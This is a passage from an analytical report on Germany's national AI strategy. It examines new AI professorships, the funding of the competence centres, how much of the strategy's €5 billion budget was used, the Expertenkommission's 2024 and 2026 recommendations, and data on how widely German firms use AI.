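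The Bitkom paper gives another reason the count could mislead. Professors who already hold an AI chair have the best chance of winning a new one, and each one who moves leaves a vacancy at another university. In late 2018, one researcher counted 15 vacant AI chairs that were hard to fill. The government answered that the Humboldt programme recruited from abroad and that its measures aimed to raise the total number of AI professors. This answer addresses the problem for the Humboldt posts but not for the other 70.

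The government had moved towards the commission's position on timing. It now described the funding as flexible and spread over several years, for the same reasons the commission had given in 2019. There was good evidence of a tight labour market, as companies that used AI had failed to fill 43 percent of their AI vacancies that year. The government also promised to press the Länder for better pay for AI professors.

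The official numbers then rose quickly. In a set of questions from 2024, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, said the government had reached its goal of 100 AI chairs on 6 May 2022. The highest official figure, 150 additional chairs, appears in Regensburger Nachrichten's *KI in Schulen*, a news article on another government reply to the same party.

If these counts are right, Harhoff was wrong to call the plan completely illusory. Growing from 28 chairs to 100 in about a year and a half required roughly 45 appointments a year. That pace is believable, since German universities had been adding about 640 professors a year across all subjects. It is still fast, because a smooth appointment takes at least a year from the advertisement, according to Huber and colleagues. Many of the appointments must have been under way when the commission wrote its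 comment, unless the government was counting broadly.

The totals do not settle the older dispute, since they do not separate posts that the strategy paid for from posts under existing programmes. They also leave out vacancies elsewhere. Repeating the 2019 count of all AI-focused chairs would be a better test, though the federal government would still get credit for chairs that others created. Bavaria alone had decided to create another 100 AI chairs. The commission's worry in 2019 had been whether universities could find enough good people, which the number of filled posts does not measure.

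More professors do not automatically mean more AI courses. To increase the number of courses, the federal government and the Länder began a separate programme in December 2021. It funded new degree programmes and single modules, according to the Bundesregierung's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Hochschulbildung* (2024). The programme was temporary. In a question about what would follow it, included in the Bundesregierung's *Verankerung von KI-Kompetenzen in der Hochschulbildung und Konsequenzen des Programmendes* (2025), the Greens gave its closing date as the end of 2025.

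### The centres

In January 2020 the government told the Free Democrats that it had finished setting up the national competence centres. There were six, all of which had grown out of existing institutions, and the research ministry was supporting them as follows:

| Centre | Location | Funding from the research ministry |
|---|---|---|
| BIFOLD, a planned merger of two centres | Berlin | about €16 million, 2019–2022 |
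| ML2R | Dortmund and Bonn | about €16 million, 2019–2022 |
| MCML | Munich | about €14 million, 2019–2022 |
| TUE.AI | Tübingen | about €13 million, 2019–2022 |
| ScaDS.AI | Dresden and Leipzig | about €11 million, 2019–2022 |
| DFKI | Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken and Bremen | up to €5.5 million a year |

The other members of the planned network of at least twelve were to be application hubs, which bring AI into a particular industry. A logistics hub already existed in Dortmund, and in February 2020 the research ministry invited applications for healthcare hubs. By counting hubs, the government could keep its target of twelve without founding six more research centres.

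The outcome for research is much closer to strengthening existing sites, as the commission advised, than to creating a dozen new institutes. An international advisory board approved the centres' expansion plans, and the government promised to double their funding by 2022.

The five university centres received only €70 million over four years, or an average of €3.5 million a year each. With the DFKI, the total comes to about €23 million a year, around 5 percent of the roughly €430 million a year planned under the original strategy. The sites also received money from other sources, as they could win project grants and Humboldt professorships. But the commission had wanted the money to go mainly to existing sites, and the centres' own budgets fall far short of that. The ministry also divided the money fairly evenly, with the best-funded university centre receiving less than one and a half times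 as much as the worst-funded. This looks more like an attempt to balance funding between regions than to concentrate it on one or two places that could compete internationally.

In the 2020 update the government promised to fund the five university centres permanently, jointly with the Länder, on condition that scientific reviewers rated them excellent. The promise did not cover the DFKI. Permanent funding matters for the professorships too, because a Land that creates a chair may have to pay for it for decades, and a four-year grant gives it little security.

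The two promises came together in Dresden and Leipzig, where the universities planned to fill up to 12 new AI chairs, as well as a Humboldt professorship, in the centre's next funding period, according to a notice from the science news service idw. Twelve would be two-fifths of the 30 chairs the government had planned for all the centres. The centre also draws on ten research institutes outside the two universities. The commission had this kind of concentration in mind in 2019, although the centre is spread over two cities and started with the smallest grant of the five.

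## Spending, use in industry and evaluation: the 2024 and 2026 reports

The Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation gave AI a full chapter again in its annual report of 28 February 2024. ChatGPT had been released fifteen months earlier, and attention had shifted to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The commission found that China and the United States led the development of AI, while Germany and Europe were far behind and risked losing more ground. It feared a loss of "technological sovereignty", by which it means an economy's ability to supply and develop an important technology itself, or at least obtain it without depending one-sidedly on another economy.

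### The 2024 advice and the OECD's review

The commission recommended that the government:

- keep up its support for basic research in AI
- create enough computing capacity for the next generation of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks
- improve the data infrastructure and release more of its own data
- work towards AI courses in schools, universities and vocational training
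- support open-source AI, including its security, and evaluate that support while it is running

The commission made the first recommendation in the hope that basic research would let Germany compete when new types of AI came along. This is more realistic than trying to overtake American companies at what they already do well.

In a separate chapter, the commission criticised how the government evaluates its research and innovation policy in general. Many of the studies ordered by ministries could not show that a policy had caused the observed changes. For example, the existing studies did not establish whether the tax allowance for research, introduced in 2020, had led companies to do more research. The commission wanted ministries to require causal analysis in their tenders, give evaluators better data and publish every study.

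The three ministries in charge of the AI strategy were reviewing its implementation at the time and had commissioned the OECD to compare Germany with other countries. The OECD (2024) published the comparison in June, drawing partly on a research programme that the German government finances. This fell slightly short of the independent monitoring the commission had asked for in 2019, but the OECD still criticised the ministries for running their own AI adoption projects under their own rules, with too little leadership from the Chancellery.

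The OECD praised German AI research but found that companies were slow to use the results, especially in manufacturing. It attributed this to a shortage of experts, investors who avoided risk, and start-ups' trouble raising venture capital. Many companies also did not know what AI could do for them, or saw no need to innovate after a decade of growth. The OECD called this "innovation fatigue". This explanation is the hardest to test, because a firm that sees no use for AI may be right about its own business.

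### How much of the €5 billion the government used

On 11 February 2026 the commission handed its next report on AI to Chancellor Friedrich Merz. Its chapter *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026) is more than twenty pages long and covers the strategy's budget in one sentence. About €5 billion had been available between 2018 and 2025, of which the government had used only €2.8 billion for specific projects by the end of 2024.

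By the end of 2024, the government had used 56 percent of the AI strategy's budget, leaving €2.2 billion for 2025, the final year. It had used an average of about €470 million a year since 2019, so it would have needed to spend almost five times that in 2025 to use the rest.

The commission does not say whether "used" means that ministries had paid the money out or only promised it to projects. The difference matters because most projects run for several years and receive their money in instalments. The commission cites the country note on Germany in the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for its figure, but the online version has a higher number for an earlier date. The Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network founded by the research ministry, has published ministry data that separate promises from payments.

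| Date | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Money put into specific projects | €3.01 billion | Plattform Lernende Systeme |
| January 2024 | Part of this already spent | €1.97 billion | Plattform Lernende Systeme |
| June 2024 | Money directed to specific projects | €3.38 billion | OECD |
| End of 2024 | Money used for specific projects | €2.8 billion | EFI |

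The €2.8 billion is probably the amount paid out, since the total promised had already passed €3 billion a year earlier. That amount is plausible, though it implies that the government spent over €800 million in 2024, about twice its annual average for the previous five years.

If promised funds count as used, the share rises to 68 percent by mid-2024. The OECD also reported that the government had distributed €3.5 billion among the ministries. About €1.5 billion had therefore not reached any ministry at the time of its 2024 survey, so slow projects cannot fully explain the shortfall.

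The commission does not explain why so little of the money was used. Unspent money is not wasted, and in 2019 the commission had advised the government to take more time over appointing professors. But the figures weaken the earlier complaint from Bitkom and others that the strategy's budget was too small. Money may still have been short in some areas, such as the competence centres, while large sums went unspent elsewhere.

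### What a causal evaluation would need

The Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation also found that there were still no robust evaluations of what the money had achieved. In an endnote, it explains that ministries do evaluate individual programmes, but mostly afterwards and purely descriptively, without systematically ruling out other causes.

It suggests regression discontinuity. Reviewers score every application, and the ministry funds all those above a cutoff. If the cutoff is 70 points out of 100, a project with 71 is hardly better than one with 69, but only the first gets money. Researchers can later compare projects just above and just below the cutoff, for example by their patents, sales or new jobs. If the funded projects do clearly better, the funding is the likely reason, because the two groups were almost alike beforehand. This method does not require the ministry to award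 any money by lottery.

The method has its own requirements:

- Ministries have to keep the scores and stick to the line, since the comparison fails if officials lift favoured projects over it.
- Evaluators need data on rejected applicants, who have little reason to supply them.
- There must be many applications near the line.
- Rejected projects must not simply get the same money elsewhere, or the effect will look smaller than it is.

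Even then, the result applies only to borderline projects and may differ for the best ones. The method would suit large funding competitions for companies but would be of little use for the six competence centres, which are too few and too different from one another.

Counts of projects or chairs cannot replace such a study, because they leave out what would have happened without the money. The government, for example, counted 150 additional AI professorships, but according to the Plattform Lernende Systeme, 85 of them were tenure-track posts that would have existed anyway. Only 42 were Humboldt professorships or chairs at the competence centres, although the government had planned 60.

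The same problem affects figures on transfer. The OECD reports that more than 250 companies have taken part in AI programmes at two institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, a large organisation for applied research, and that 30 percent of them went on to run AI systems. The programmes can't be credited with all of this adoption, because companies that sign up are already interested in AI and some would have introduced it anyway.

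The strategy's effect would also be hard to see in national statistics, even if the money was very well spent, because the strategy is small compared with total AI spending. EFI cites an estimate that public and private AI-related spending in Germany came to about €22 billion in 2023. The strategy's average of €470 million a year is roughly 2 percent of that.

In its country note, the OECD found that the strategy still had no detailed roadmap with steps and dates, and almost no targets or indicators. The commission had made the same criticism in 2019.

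### From publications to products

The commission compares Germany with other countries at three stages between research and the market, using counts of papers, patent applications and notable models. German researchers published 14,415 papers on AI in 2024, the most in the EU and the fifth most of any country. Between 2020 and 2022, applicants from Germany filed 1,709 transnational AI patent applications, which are those made through the international patent system or at the European Patent Office. This was also the most in the EU, but far behind the United States and China and well behind Japan and South Korea. Germany produced nine notable AI models between 2023 and 2025, compared with eleven in France and 24 in the EU as a whole. The United States led by a wide margin.

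EFI concludes that Germany and the EU are capable in research, average in patented inventions and comparatively poor at developing innovative products, which it calls a familiar picture. The OECD broadly agrees in its review.

The evidence is strongest for research. Germany reacted late to neural networks, but its researchers do not seem to have done so with generative AI. The topic made up 13.4 percent of their AI papers in 2024, compared with 16.9 percent in the United States and 8.7 percent in China. The commission cannot judge the quality of the papers because most are too recent to have been cited much.

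The number of notable models is a weaker measure of products. It comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which includes a model if it meets any one of several criteria, such as more than 5,000 citations, high training costs or a million monthly users. An academic model can therefore qualify without reaching the market, and most of the German models come from research institutions, often working with American partners. DeepL, deepset and Bosch are the only German companies that appear in the commission's account. A manufacturer that builds good AI into its machines would not normally appear in such a count.

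The number of AI companies is somewhat more encouraging. In February 2025 the business database Crunchbase listed 1,980 in Germany, more than in any other EU country and the seventh most in the world. Almost a third of them were less than five years old, nearly the same share as in the United States. Finding investors is harder. In 2025, investors from the EU put $13.1 billion of venture capital into AI, about a ninth as much as American investors.

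None of these figures can show whether the strategy worked. The patent applications date from 2020 to 2022, when much of the money was still unspent. A low number of models does not prove the strategy failed, because Germany might have produced even fewer without it.

### AI in companies

Companies have taken up AI quickly since the OECD's review. According to Eurostat surveys cited by EFI, 11.6 percent of German firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023 and 26.0 percent in 2025. Germany came eighth in the EU, well behind Denmark with 42.0 percent but above the EU average in every size group:

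| Firms using AI in 2025 | Germany | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 employees | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| 50 to 249 employees | 35.6% | 30.4% |
| 250 or more employees | 57.0% | 55.0% |

A second survey, carried out for the commission, found an even faster rise for generative AI. In manufacturing, the sector that had worried the OECD, the share of firms using it rose from 28.1 percent in 2023 to 55.7 percent in 2025.

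The commission warns against reading too much into the survey results, because the surveys do not record how firms use AI. Eurostat counts a company as an AI user if it uses at least one of eight technologies, including software that generates text. A firm where staff draft letters with a chatbot can count the same as one that controls its production with AI. The commission's own survey counted a firm if some of its employees used generative AI.

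The rise also coincided with the spread of cheap tools that anyone could use without help from a federal programme. Crediting the strategy would require evidence that AI use grew faster among the firms the strategy reached than among similar firms it did not reach.

Many programmes could be compared in this way. The Plattform Lernende Systeme lists 150 publicly funded transfer hubs and 31 grant programmes open to small and medium-sized firms, though many of them are for digitalisation generally. The commission calls the funding landscape fragmented, a milder version of its earlier warning against spreading money too thinly. The best-known measure, the AI trainers who work with companies, remains small. There are now about 100 trainers, three times as many as in 2019, but they cost only €28.7 million from 2021 to 2024, less than 1 percent of the €5 billion. Most of the competence centres,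 by contrast, lean towards basic research.

### What the commission wanted in 2026

In 2026 the commission hardly discusses the strategy's original measures. It wants the government to orient its AI policy toward Europe, with France as its main partner, and not to defend national interests in every case. It also hopes for a third centre of AI beside the United States and China, built together with Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Companies should jointly develop an open-source foundation model with public support, and the EU and its member states should become permanent customers for it.

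Its most ambitious demand is that the EU provide 10 to 15 percent of the world's computing capacity within five years. The target is measurable and has a date, as the commission has always wanted from the government, but the commission does not explain how it arrived at the number or what reaching it would cost.

Germany is starting from a low level of computing power. Public sources record about 26,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip) in its large data centres. A single public facility in Jülich has about 24,000. The underlying data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's large data centres, so the commission treats them as a guide to relative size. By that measure, Germany is orders of magnitude behind the United States. The OECD counted computing power among Germany's strengths in 2024, but it was referring to computing power for researchers and comparing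 Germany mainly with the rest of Europe.

Public computers do not help companies much, because EU state aid rules let companies use them only for early, pre-competitive work. EFI therefore wants private firms to build most of the computing capacity, but they face high electricity prices and can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. In *Künstliche Intelligenz muss in die Anwendung kommen* (2026), EFI's press release on the report, commission member Joachim Henkel called for better conditions for private investors.

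The commission is wary of the EU's plan for five "AI gigafactories", data centres that would each have about 100,000 H100-equivalents and cost €3 billion to €5 billion. Public money would cover up to 35 percent of the initial investment but not the running costs, and the chips last only three to five years. The commission worries that politicians will choose the sites and then have to keep subsidising them. It recommends building the centres in stages and monitoring how much all publicly funded centres are used and for what. This monitoring could reveal unused capacity but could not measure the benefit of the computing done there.

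The commission has changed its position on data protection. In 2019 it looked for ways to work within the European rules, but it now wants to change the General Data Protection Regulation, which forbids the use of personal data without a legal basis. It suggests reversing this principle for generative AI, so that developers could use data as long as they did not misuse them. It reports that legal worries had delayed some German research models by months, and that their developers released them only for non-commercial use. Meanwhile, American companies were successfully selling models in Europe that they had not trained according to European rules.

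This is a disadvantage for European developers, but the Expertenkommission says little about what people would lose if companies no longer needed permission in advance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed more limited exceptions, and members of the European Parliament and civil society groups warned that even these could weaken fundamental rights.

As in 2019, the commission hopes that companies will share industrial data, but progress has been slow. In an April 2025 Bitkom survey, 9 percent of firms used shared data spaces and another 40 percent were considering it.

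### Federal policy since 2025

The Merz government has set up a ministry for digital affairs and the modernisation of the state, and has made AI one of the key technologies in its new research programme, the Hightech Agenda Deutschland. The agenda provides about €1.5 billion for AI, less than the €2.2 billion left in the old strategy's budget at the end of 2024. The commission's AI chapter does not make clear whether the two sums overlap.

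Germany is also contributing €1 billion to an industrial AI project with twelve other EU countries. The project started in November 2025 and is meant to produce new foundation models and specialised models for industry. Companies have been able to apply since December 2025.

The commission welcomes the agenda's focus on selected technologies but again raises questions about measurement. It asks for clear indicators of impact and firm timetables for AI in public administration. The government plans to monitor the whole agenda, and the commission wants it to disclose how much it spends on each part. The commission also recommends analysing web text to track how widely the key technologies spread.

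Disclosure would prevent another dispute over what "used" means. Finding out what the money achieves will take more preparation, because ministries need to record the scores of all applicants, including those they reject, starting with the first round of funding.
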